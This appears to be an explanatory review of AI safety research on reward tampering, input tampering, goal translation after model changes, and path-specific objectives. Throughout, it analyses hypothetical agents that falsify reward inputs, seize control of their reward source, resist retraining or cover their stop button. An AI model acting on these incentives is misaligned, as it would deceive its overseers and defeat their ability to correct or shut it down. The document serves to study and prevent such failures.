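An agent can also ignore changes because of how it learns, whatever its world model contains. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen actions a supervisor or a fault may replace. The Q-learning algorithm values each next state by the best action available there, even if a supervisor will then impose a different one. The paper proves that Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. A Q-learning agent therefore has no incentive to hide from the supervisor or disable an off switch, but it also doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself. Agents trained with evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, do have an incentive to evade interventions.

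Langlois and Everitt show that one version of Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm that learns the value of the policy it is following, ends up with the same behaviour as the off-policy algorithm Q-learning. The dividing line is therefore not between on-policy and off-policy algorithms, contrary to Everitt and Hutter's earlier suggestion. Langlois and Everitt's theorems concern replaced actions, not altered reward functions, so they only suggest which algorithms would be TI-ignoring.

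Small errors in a world model are less dangerous than a missing variable. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that earns between 0 and 1 at each step, with a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step. After every history and action, its model's probability for any set of possible next observations is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. If the agent optimises perfectly within that model, the most it can lose is

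$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}.$$

The bound is the same whether or not the agent can modify itself, and it does not grow over time, because the agent never makes a modification that looks worse in its nearly correct model. By contrast, an agent that optimises imperfectly, with initial choices that fall short of the best value by up to $\epsilon$, may modify itself so that the loss grows to $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ by time $t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the loss could reach its maximum of 100 after about 1,150 steps.

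The guarantee for wrong models weakens quickly as the error grows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem limits the loss to about 18 out of 100 for an error of 0.001, but only to 99.5 for an error of 0.01. The theorem also assumes that self-modification is an explicit action whose effect on later behaviour the agent already knows. It therefore doesn't cover a rover whose model has no connection between hitting a rock and changing its objective.

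### When the model merges the parameters with the task

The state-based assumption separates the state from the reward parameters, but the computer that stores the parameters is part of the world. Everitt and colleagues suggest that for an agent acting in the wider world, the state could be that of the entire universe as physics describes it, which would include the parameters. The design then works only if the reward function scores the task-relevant parts of the state and ignores the stored parameters, and a learned model may not represent the two separately.

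Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers. (This example is not from the paper, but the result follows from its assumptions.) A settings file holds the number of points per parcel, and a tally shows the points earned. The setting stays at 1 throughout training, so the tally always equals the number of parcels delivered, and the robot's model learns a single variable, "progress", for both. The reward function gives 1 point per unit of progress. Later, the robot sees a technician change the setting to 5. The tally rises faster, and the model learns that editing the file increases progress.

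The robot now expects 10 units of progress from delivering 10 parcels, or 50 if it edits the file first. Its current reward function scores these plans at 10 and 50, so it edits the file. If its model had separate variables for the parcels and the tally, and the reward function scored only the parcels, both plans would score 10.

Both kinds of agent would make this mistake. A TI-considering agent would avoid the edit only if it predicted that the edit would make its later actions work against its current goal. It would not predict that here, because a robot that earns 5 points per parcel still delivers parcels.

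Other merges are harmless, and one could even make a TI-considering agent easier to correct. Suppose nine in ten software updates fix bugs in the robot's decision-making, and each fix leads to 2 extra deliveries. Each of the other updates changes its reward function, a loss of 10 deliveries by the current function's standard. A TI-considering robot that can tell the two kinds apart accepts the fixes and blocks the changes. If its model instead has one variable for all updates, it expects an average gain of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 deliveries and accepts everything. But if one update in four changed the reward function, the average would be 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10 = −1, and the robot would block everything, including the fixes. A TI-ignoring robot would have no reason to block any of them, because it plans as if its current way of choosing actions would continue.

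### When the model connects the parameters wrongly

The design can also fail if the model has a separate variable for the reward parameters but gives them an effect on the world that they don't have. Suppose that, in a delivery robot's model, a second robot reads its reward parameters and shares a lift only with robots that are rewarded for helping it. Access to the lift would allow 4 more deliveries. However, if the delivery robot changed its parameters to get access, it would then help the second robot during time it could have used for 6 deliveries.

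A TI-considering robot expects a net change of 4 − 6 = −2 deliveries, so it leaves its parameters alone. A TI-ignoring robot counts only the 4 extra deliveries and changes its parameters. If the second robot can't read anyone's parameters, the TI-ignoring robot loses 6 deliveries and gains none. If helping had reduced its deliveries by only 3, the TI-considering robot would have changed its parameters too. Although the proof for TI-ignoring agents needs fewer assumptions, these agents are more vulnerable when their model breaks the privacy assumption, because they ignore what they would lose by becoming a different agent.

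A false belief that the parameters are informative affects only TI-considering agents. Suppose that in a TI-considering robot's model, a person in the building corrects its parameters whenever they go wrong, but an automatic script actually makes the corrections. The robot could change a parameter on purpose to find out from the response whether anyone is there. It would learn nothing about people, but its incentive to tamper is the same as if its model were right. A TI-ignoring robot has no such incentive, because it plans as if it would never use its later parameters as evidence.

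The uninformativeness assumption may also be hard to satisfy when the agent is still learning how the world works. For this case, Everitt and colleagues also require that the reward parameters and the unknown facts about the world do not affect each other or share a cause. But users often choose a reward function because of what they know. Someone who knows that the floor of a room is weak may penalise the robot for entering it, and the penalty then gives the robot information about the floor. A TI-considering robot could have a reason to provoke further corrections to find out what else the user knows.

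A TI-considering agent may also protect the wrong object. Suppose a robot's live reward parameters are in its memory, and the system copies them to a file each night. The robot's model reverses this causal link, so it treats the file as setting the parameters in memory. The robot would guard the file but would not stop a hacker from changing its memory. It also would not resist if its user corrected the live parameters. A TI-ignoring robot would guard neither copy, so the mistake would not affect it.

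## Rewards based on beliefs, and mistakes about where reward comes from

Current-reward-function optimisation scores predicted states of the world, but a real reward program receives only sensor readings, such as camera images or GPS coordinates. So an agent that gains nothing by rewriting the program may still gain by giving it false readings.

### Input tampering

Input tampering means changing how the reward function's inputs relate to the facts they should represent, beyond the range of variation the designer intended. A robot normally changes what its camera shows when it turns its head, but taping a picture over the lens is tampering. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

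If the reward function receives only the observation $O_t$ at each time $t$, the agent's score for each future step is $R(O_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$. Freezing the parameters $\Theta_k$ does not prevent $O_t$ from being falsified, and the current function gives a false observation the same score as an identical true one.

Everitt and colleagues adapt their grid of rocks and diamonds to show this. The agent and its reward function now share a view of only four tiles near the agent, and the reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Special tiles let the agent stick a picture of a diamond or a rock over part of its view, and the pictures follow it around. It earns the most by collecting four diamond pictures and then walking to the goal area. The pictures block the agent's own view, which discourages tampering a little. If the reward function had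 a separate camera, the agent could tamper with that camera's view and still see where it was going.

An earlier version of the problem is Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* sets out their argument that a reward-maximising agent will use it. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let $r$ be the average reward it can earn without the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and ignoring it is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$. The agent therefore chooses the box once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-r)$, which is two thirds if $r$ is 0.5. Exploring can raise $P$ above this threshold.

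One possible fix is a reward function that depends on everything the agent has done and gives reward only if the agent has followed a sequence of actions known to complete the task. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, a designer who knew the right sequence could simply program the agent to follow it.

### Computing reward from beliefs

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from what the agent believes about the world, so that observations matter only as evidence. Let $h$ be the agent's history of actions and observations, $q$ its learned model, and $z$ a possible history of the model's hidden states. The utility of $h$ is

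$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z),$$

where $u_q(h,z)$ is the utility if the hidden history really was $z$. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its lens knows that it did so. Its belief about the real diamonds stays the same, and so does its utility.

Hibbard's example has three on/off variables that follow an almost fixed cycle. The agent can observe two of them, and it earns 1 at each step if its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. The third variable copies one of the visible variables a step later, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. If the agent overwrites that observation, it has to predict the visible variable instead, and the prediction fails 1% of the time. The longer it goes without the real observation, the closer its accuracy gets to chance. Hibbard proves that the agent will not overwrite its observations.

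The proof covers only this example. It also relies on the world being slightly unpredictable, because in a deterministic world an agent with an accurate model would have no further need to look.

The remedy also requires a utility function that scores the right part of the model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that some utility functions assign high utility to self-delusion. If utility is defined as the reward signal that reaches the agent, then a state in which a device holds that signal at 1 has a utility of 1. The agent correctly believes that the signal is 1, and its utility function scores nothing else.

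Because the agent learns its model after the designer has written the utility function, the designer can't refer directly to a variable in the model. In Hibbard's approach, the designer instead writes a description, and the agent looks for a variable that matches it. The description in his example is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works because the learned model has exactly one such variable. If the model had none, the agent would either fail or keep exploring until it found one, and if the model had several, the description would be ambiguous. Hibbard expects designers to write descriptions flexible enough for the physical world, such as "John Smith is healthy", which requires the model to represent both John Smith and health.

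When an agent's rewards are based on its beliefs, a wrong world model gives it the wrong goal as well as wrong expectations. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledges that errors in the environment model cause errors in a utility function built on it. Even without serious errors, the utility function only approximates what the designers intended, because the agent has limited experience and computing power.

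Training may also fail to produce the variable at all. Everitt and colleagues note that tracking progress on a task helps a model predict observations only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. In their grid, sticking on a fifth picture removes all the pictures and clears the agent's view, so remembering where the real diamonds are helps the model predict what the agent would then see. If pictures permanently covered the whole view, the real diamonds would never affect another observation, and training would not encourage the model to track them.

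### When the same numbers mean something else

A belief-based reward function takes as input a belief state, a list of numbers summarising what the agent has learned so far. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent is 90% confident that it is in state 1. Everitt and colleagues point out that one predictive model might encode this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9).

Suppose the designer wants state 1 and writes a reward function that returns the first number in the agent's belief state, which is its confidence in state 1. When the agent is 90% confident of state 1, its reward is 0.9. Engineers then retrain the model, and the new version stores its confidence in state 2 first. The same belief now gives a reward of 0.1, and the agent can raise that to 0.9 by making the world 90% likely to be in state 2. The agent now works towards the opposite goal, even though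 the retrained model predicts just as well as the old one and the reward function hasn't changed.

A TI-considering agent therefore has a reason to resist retraining, and resisting could preserve its model's errors. It could also accept the retraining but make sure someone updates the reward function to match. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its future predictive model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private. It will let the engineers retrain it and then pursue whatever the old reward function happens to reward in the new code.

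Everitt and colleagues say that, even with a fixed model, belief-based rewards prevent input tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent may look for belief states that the function misinterprets.

Suppose a cleaning robot's belief state includes one number for the dust in the room and another for the dust it expects to see in its next camera image. The lights are always on during training, so the two numbers match. Engineers fit a reward function to these belief states, and the function ends up using the number for the image instead of the one for the room. The robot can then earn full reward by switching off the lights, even though its belief state still correctly records that the room is dirty.

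This failure can happen even if the robot doesn't tamper with its model. Everitt and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because if an agent leaves its model alone, the relationship between the world and the agent's belief states stays stable, so someone could in principle learn to interpret those states.

### Carrying a goal over to new categories

Retraining may also change which categories the model uses. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the goal may no longer refer to anything in the model.

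de Blanc's solution is to translate the new model's states into the old one's and then apply the old utility function. The method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. A map $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map $\psi$ goes the other way. The agent chooses the two maps to minimise

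$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The product $\psi T_0^x \phi$ means translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of action $x$ there, and translating the prediction back. Good maps let each model stand in for the other.

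de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, produced a map that sends each end to the matching end, the second cell to the second and the fourth to the third. It splits the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The agent's translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

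The same maps give less obvious results for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the translated utility would be 1 in the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 in the middle one, so it would stand in the fourth. In the reverse case, an agent with a five-cell model wants to stand in the middle cell and then adopts the four-cell model, which has no middle cell. De Blanc's maps give the second cell a utility of 0.270 and the third 0.283, so the agent would go to the third. But the corridor is symmetrical, and the difference of 0.013 comes only from where the search happened to stop.

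de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it becomes too expensive to compute for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same and that both models divide time into steps of the same length. And because it compares only the structure of the models, it can't distinguish two states that produce the same observations and respond in the same way to every action. If a person would care which of those states the world is in, the method could not reliably preserve that preference.

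An agent could avoid translating its goal if the goal referred only to its inputs, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because people care about the agent's effects on the world, and inputs are only a proxy for those effects, which the agent may try to manipulate.

### The paperclip counter

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent with a goal of that kind. Engineers want the agent to make paperclips, so they place a sensor where it should make them. At each time step, the sensor sends its count to input registers in the agent's computer. The reward function extracts the number that these registers will hold from the agent's prediction of the future state.

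Holtman chose this design because it works even if engineers can't interpret most of the agent's model. They need only be able to extract predicted sensor readings and check them against the real ones. But it makes the agent an optimiser of the number in the registers. If its model represents the hardware accurately enough, the agent can consider three kinds of plan:

- making more paperclips
- altering the sensor so that it reports a higher count
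- altering its own computer so that a higher count appears directly in the registers.

Altering the computer could destroy other things inside it, including safety software. Tampering can also seem worthwhile to an agent even when it is unlikely to succeed. A 1% chance of putting $10^{10000}$ in the registers gives a higher expected reward than any amount of honest production.

A cruder model would make this agent safer. If the model had a single variable for the paperclips and the count, the only way the agent would know to raise the count would be to make paperclips. The argument from capability counts against this design, because a more capable agent will have learned variables for the sensor and the registers.

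### Two explanations for the same rewards

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a very advanced agent would work this out for itself. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program recognises the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward.

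If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well. One is that reward is the number on the box, and the other is that reward is the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's computer than the camera is.

The agent can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If its reward matches the paper, the box hypothesis is false. Four assumptions lead to this experiment:

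- A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth its cost.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis.
- The experiment is cheap.

For example, suppose the box will keep showing 0.6 if the agent behaves as intended, the agent has 100 steps left, and the test means giving up one step's reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can then hold up a "1" for the other 99 steps, gaining an extra 0.4 each time. The test raises its expected total reward if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of more than $0.6/(0.4 \times 99)$, or about 1.5%. This threshold rises to 37.5% with only five steps left and falls to about 1.5 in a million with a million steps left. For this reason, Cohen considers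 short-sighted agents a possible solution.

Whether the assumption about bias holds depends on the agent's surroundings. Cohen thinks it fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is then a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet and a computer that simulates chess. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

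Engineers could try to make the camera hypothesis less plausible by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to signal that the resulting reward doesn't count. Cohen replies that the hypothesis needs only a small amendment: reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen still thinks researchers should investigate whether enough interventions like this could create a useful bias. If each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability, as in Hibbard's model, the camera hypothesis would have to be about 7 bits longer than the box hypothesis to deter the agent with 100 steps left, and about 20 bits longer with a million steps left. The required bias therefore grows slowly with the agent's horizon, but repeating the same intervention doesn't keep adding to the bias, because one exception covers every button press.

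If the agent runs the test, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could remove it. The paper also assumes that gaining such control is possible and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for it. With these assumptions added, it concludes that the agent would outcompete humanity for energy and other resources.

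The agent that believes the box hypothesis has the wrong model, because its reward actually comes through the camera. Yet it behaves as its designer hoped, and correcting its error makes it dangerous.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to a belief-based reward function, because the agent already has the function and doesn't need to infer from experience what is rewarded. The ambiguity returns if engineers fit the function to examples. The cleaning robot's training data were consistent with rewarding either a clean room or a clean image, and the fitting process produced a function that rewarded a clean image.

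### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Some alignment researchers object that an agent trained with reward need not want reward. Many training methods adjust a neural network so that rewarded actions become more likely, without any planning. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The computations active at the time mostly concern trash, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns how the button works, it has no habit of seeking reward that would make it press the button. It may even avoid pressing the button because it foresees that doing so would train it to stop collecting trash.

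On this view, knowing that training selects for high reward isn't enough to tell us what the agent wants, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward, such as trash ending up in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people make that their overriding goal.

Cohen answers that an agent can't do some tasks well without deliberately seeking reward. For example, an agent might have to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must guess what earns reward, test its guesses and act on the results, which means it is optimising reward whatever its deeper motives are.

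This shows that such an agent must use reward as evidence of what to do, but not that it would choose reward over the task when the two conflict. A monk can understand that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it. So the objection is serious for networks that learn habits. It has less force against agents like Holtman's, whose programmers write the planning procedure to maximise predicted reward. It also has less force against language models, which learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins and have occasionally tampered with it in experiments.

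### Capping the reward

Holtman's partial remedy for the paperclip agent is to replace the count with $\min(M, \text{count})$, where $M$ is a generous estimate of how many paperclips the agent could ever make in one step. Holtman uses 5,000. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, no plan can then be worth more than

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t M = \frac{M}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $B$ is 500,000, so the tiny chance of an astronomical count no longer dominates the agent's choice. Tampering still reduces the number of paperclips made by the same amount.

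Say the agent can make 4,000 paperclips per step without tampering, for a total value of 400,000. Tampering would take ten steps, during which it would make none. If the tampering succeeds, the registers show 5,000 per step from then on, and if it fails, the agent goes back to work. With a 1% chance of success, the attempt is worth about 363,000, so the agent keeps making paperclips. But if the chance of success is above about 42%, tampering is the better plan despite the cap.

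The cap rules out enormous rewards but leaves a gap between the reward the agent gets by doing its task and the maximum. The magic box's number is already capped at 1, and the gap between 0.6 and 1 was enough to make the experiment worthwhile for the agent. A designer could close the gap by lowering $M$ to 4,000, but then the agent would gain nothing from finding a better way to make paperclips. Holtman suggests letting people update $M$ as the agent runs.

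Holtman also proposes alarm sensors around the counter and the computer, with a penalty of $\beta B$ for each time step in which they detect an intrusion. If the agent expects to get past the alarms undetected 99% of the time and $\beta = 200$, the expected penalty is at least $0.01 \times 200 \times B = 2B$, more than any tampering plan could gain. But any object entering the protected zone sets off the alarm, so a very large penalty gives the agent a reason to spend resources on defending the zone, which could endanger bystanders.

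The deterrent also depends on the agent's estimate of the chance that the alarms will detect tampering. If the true chance is 1% but the agent's model has it at 0.1%, the expected penalty falls to $0.2B$, and tampering may be worthwhile again. If the model omits the alarms, the agent expects no penalty.

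## Path-specific objectives

Alarms and penalties deter tampering by making it less worthwhile to the agent. A path-specific objective instead leaves the gain from tampering out of the agent's calculation. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalised an early version of this idea, which came from Chris Olah. The agent picks the action that brings the most reward, but ignores any effect the action has through the program that computes the reward. Even if it foresees that rewriting the program would raise its reward, it doesn't count the increase. Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea to plans with many steps and to any delicate variable.

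### Delicate variables and stability

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily bring about harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. A designer may have no acceptable way to rank beliefs from best to worst, and a system that gains reward by changing them could do a lot of damage. A reward may also fail for other reasons. The law may forbid an agent to influence a market price on purpose, whatever the reward for doing so. If the delicate variable is the reward function itself, changing it may also remove any penalty for doing so.

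Removing the agent's incentive to influence a variable makes the outcome safe only if the variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling and rough handling. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already think for themselves while being influenced from many directions. However, nobody has a general way to prove that a variable is stable, although one harmful side effect is enough to prove that it isn't.

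### How the objective scores an action

The designer first chooses a default action $\bar a$, such as doing nothing, and a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions. The next step is to estimate how the delicate variable $Z$ would evolve after the default action. Call the result $Z_{\bar a}$. The agent then scores each action $a$ that it could really take by the expected value of

$$U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

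which is the total utility if the agent did $a$ and then followed $\pi$, while $Z$ took the values it would have taken after $\bar a$. An ordinary agent would let $Z$ respond to $a$. Here only the rest of the world does.

Since every action is assigned the same values of $Z$, no path runs from the decision through $Z$ to utility, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive over $Z$. It has no incentive to keep $Z$ constant either. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider this an advantage when $Z$ is a person's preferences, because good arguments and new evidence should be able to change them.

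Holtman gives an example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A website suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves if they don't click on one. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who reads one panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Five cat posts bring an expected $0.5 + 0.5^2 + \dots + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$ clicks, while five panda posts bring $5 \times 0.4 = 2$. An ordinary click-maximiser therefore shows pandas. If the user's preferences are the delicate variable and the system holds them at their starting values in its calculation, the panda posts score $0.4 + 0.4^2 + \dots + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66$, and the system shows cats.

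Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate $Z_{\bar a}$:

- A policy baseline simulates what would happen to $Z$ under some other policy that the designer trusts. They consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how $Z$ normally changes from one step to the next, so the designer has to know its natural course.
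- A fixed state keeps $Z$ at its present value, which works if the designer can record that value and expects little change.

Current-reward-function optimisation is a fixed-state version of a path-specific objective, with the reward parameters as the delicate variable. Other methods, such as decoupled approval and *MONA* (2025), build related restrictions into training.

These estimates must not depend on anything the agent's action influences. If the website scored its first suggestion using preferences measured after the user read that post, the agent would again have an incentive to show a panda.

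### What experiments cannot reveal

For an effect that takes one step, a designer can calculate the path-specific score from experiments. Over several steps this is generally impossible, even with unlimited data. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved that the problem arises exactly when the action influences some variable $W$ that affects the outcome along both a path the designer keeps and one the designer cuts. They call $W$ a "recanting witness" because, like a witness who changes their story, it must take the value it would have under the real action along the kept path and the value it would have under the default action along the cut path.

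Suppose a website shows each new user article A or article B, after which the user stays or leaves. Those who stay acquire a taste for the site's main topic. They click on a second article only if they are still there and have the taste. The taste is the delicate variable, and A is the default. Experiments show that two thirds of users stay after A and one third after B. The following two accounts, which use numbers from a proof by Avin and colleagues, both fit:

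| Share of users | First account: stay after A? | First account: stay after B? | Second account: stay after A? | Second account: stay after B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third | no | yes | yes | yes |
| one third | yes | no | yes | no |
| one third | yes | no | no | no |

To score B, the system has to count users who would stay after B and would also have acquired the taste after A, which means users who would stay in both cases. There are none in the first account, so B scores 0, but they make up a third of all users in the second, so B scores 1/3. No experiment can tell the two accounts apart, because nobody can show the same new user both A first and B first.

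Staying is the recanting witness here. In a plan with many steps, most ordinary state variables are also recanting witnesses, because they affect both later rewards and later values of the delicate variable.

Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. A simulator also avoids the problem, because an engineer can rerun it with the same random numbers and a different action. For real-world data, *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still treats such effects as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four methods for one kind of path-specific effect, using measured proxies for unobserved causes.

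A planning agent will still produce a score by running its own world model under both actions, but the score depends on a part of the model that no data could have corrected. Carey adds that Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't help, because it shows only that robust agents learn what would happen under interventions, not how the same individual would have fared in two incompatible situations.

This error does limited damage. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an inaccurate estimate of $Z_{\bar a}$ still removes the incentive to control $Z$, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action. The website may misjudge how many clicks B will bring, but it won't choose B to change people's tastes.

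### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path always works, but the ice cream melts on the way, so the reward is only 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person standing on it blocks the agent. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path.

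The person's position is the delicate variable, and the designer uses the fixed-state estimate, so the agent scores every plan as if the person will stay on the path. The last column of this table shows a variation on their example in which the agent has the wrong model.

| Plan | Ordinary agent | Position held fixed | Position merged with "path is clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
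| Barge, then take the short path | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the position held fixed, barging seems useless and the agent takes the long path. (Barging and then taking the long path would also score 1, so the agent needs some small cost of effort or delay to make it leave the person alone. The objective removes the reason to push people but doesn't supply a reason not to.)

The agent with the path-specific objective still reacts to where the person really is. One version takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path, since the person is no longer on it. Farquhar and colleagues evaluate the agents with a hidden score that subtracts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent gets −1, the agent with the path-specific objective gets 1, and the version with random actions averages 0.9.

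Suppose the agent's world model has a single variable, "path is clear", instead of separate variables for the person's position and the state of the path. The designer treats it as ordinary state, because the agent should be free to drag a fallen branch out of the way. Barging clears the path, and a clear path leads to 10. The model has no separate variable for the person's position that could be held fixed, so the agent barges.

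The designer could instead declare the merged variable delicate. The agent would then leave the person alone, but it would also take the long way around every fallen branch. As with total cholesterol, holding the variable fixed would also have no clear meaning in the real world.

### The robot's stop signal

For the robot with the stop button, the delicate variable should be the stop signal the robot receives, rather than the supervisor's attempt to press the button, which the cover doesn't affect.

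The default action is to leave the button alone, in which case a signal arrives with probability 0.2. The robot uses this probability to score both options. Leaving the button alone scores 0.8 × 10 = 8 and covering it scores 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so the robot leaves it alone.

The robot doesn't need the right probability to make this choice. If it believes that signals arrive with probability $p$, leaving the button uncovered scores $10(1-p)$ and covering it scores $10(1-p) - 1$, so covering loses by 1 whatever $p$ is. This also helps with a requirement from a discussion of Taylor's proposal, that an agent should be able to react to warnings of a shutdown without trying to influence the button. If the robot sees the supervisor walking towards the panel before it decides, its estimate can rise to 0.9. It may then put down anything fragile, but it still prefers to leave the button uncovered, which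 scores 1, while covering it scores 0. If a designer fixed the probability at 0.2, the robot couldn't use the warning to prepare.

If the robot's model omits the signal, the path-specific objective has nothing to hold fixed. This does no harm if the model treats stops as unavoidable noise, because the robot then expects covering the button only to reduce its reward. But the robot that learned its average reward for bare and covered panels still covers the button.

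Misplacement is more dangerous, because the designer can find the variable and may believe that the objective is working. Suppose the robot's software logs a "fault" whenever the motors cut out, including when the supervisor stops it. In the robot's model, an uncovered button leads to faults, and faults stop the robot. The model also contains the stop signal, but has no arrow from the signal to stopping, so the designer changes nothing by holding the signal at its default value. The fault variable is treated as ordinary state, so it still changes with the cover in the model. Covering the button scores 10 − 1 = 9 and leaving it uncovered scores 8, so the robot covers it.

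A learned model may also split the effect between the two variables. If it attributes a share $w$ of the stops to faults that the cover prevents and the rest to the signal, covering the button scores

$$10 \times (0.8 + 0.2w) - 1 = 7 + 2w.$$

The robot covers the button once $w$ exceeds one half. The design tolerates a fairly bad model here only because the cover is expensive. If the cover cost nothing, the robot would cover the button at any $w$ above zero.

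### Why a model might use the wrong variable

Armstrong and Gorman describe how ordinary training could produce this kind of error. Their example is a mobile game whose algorithm matches players in order to sell weapons. It pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive, flashy weapon. The player loses, blames the loss on the weapon, and buys one. To stop this, the designer makes the player's ranking of the weapons the delicate variable, so the algorithm has to predict purchases as if the ranking had stayed the same.

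The correction works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy sword that is no better. The player learns from either opponent that swords are useful, and only the player's ranking of the two swords depends on the opponent. With that ranking held fixed, the algorithm predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword after meeting either opponent, so it gains nothing from the flashy sword.

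If the expensive weapon is a mace, a player who loses to it learns both to overvalue maces and to fight with one. Players who buy maces in the data have changed in both ways, so a model that predicts purchases from a player's ranking of weapons and a model that predicts them from the player's skills both fit. The objective depends on what a player would buy with the new skills and the old ranking, a combination that never occurs. The ranking model predicts a sword for this case, while the skills model predicts a mace. An algorithm that uses the skills model therefore keeps pushing maces as if there were no correction.

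A larger data set may contain a few players with this combination, but they will be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never noticed which weapon was stronger and bought the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then base its treatment of every player on that artist.

Holtman suggests also holding the player's skills fixed, and then any other variable that carries the same information. Each addition also removes some of the algorithm's legitimate ways of predicting sales, and Holtman remarks that a designer who continues long enough might as well choose opponents at random. The robot's problem has a more direct remedy, because engineers can send stop signals without logging a fault, and log faults without stopping the robot. A model trained on such shifts could no longer substitute one for the other. It is much harder to give a person skills without changing their opinions.

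### Recommending articles

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a simulation of content recommendation that Krueger and colleagues had built. Small neural networks choose which of 10 types of article to show each of 10 types of user, and get a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. All users become more interested in the types of article they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones.

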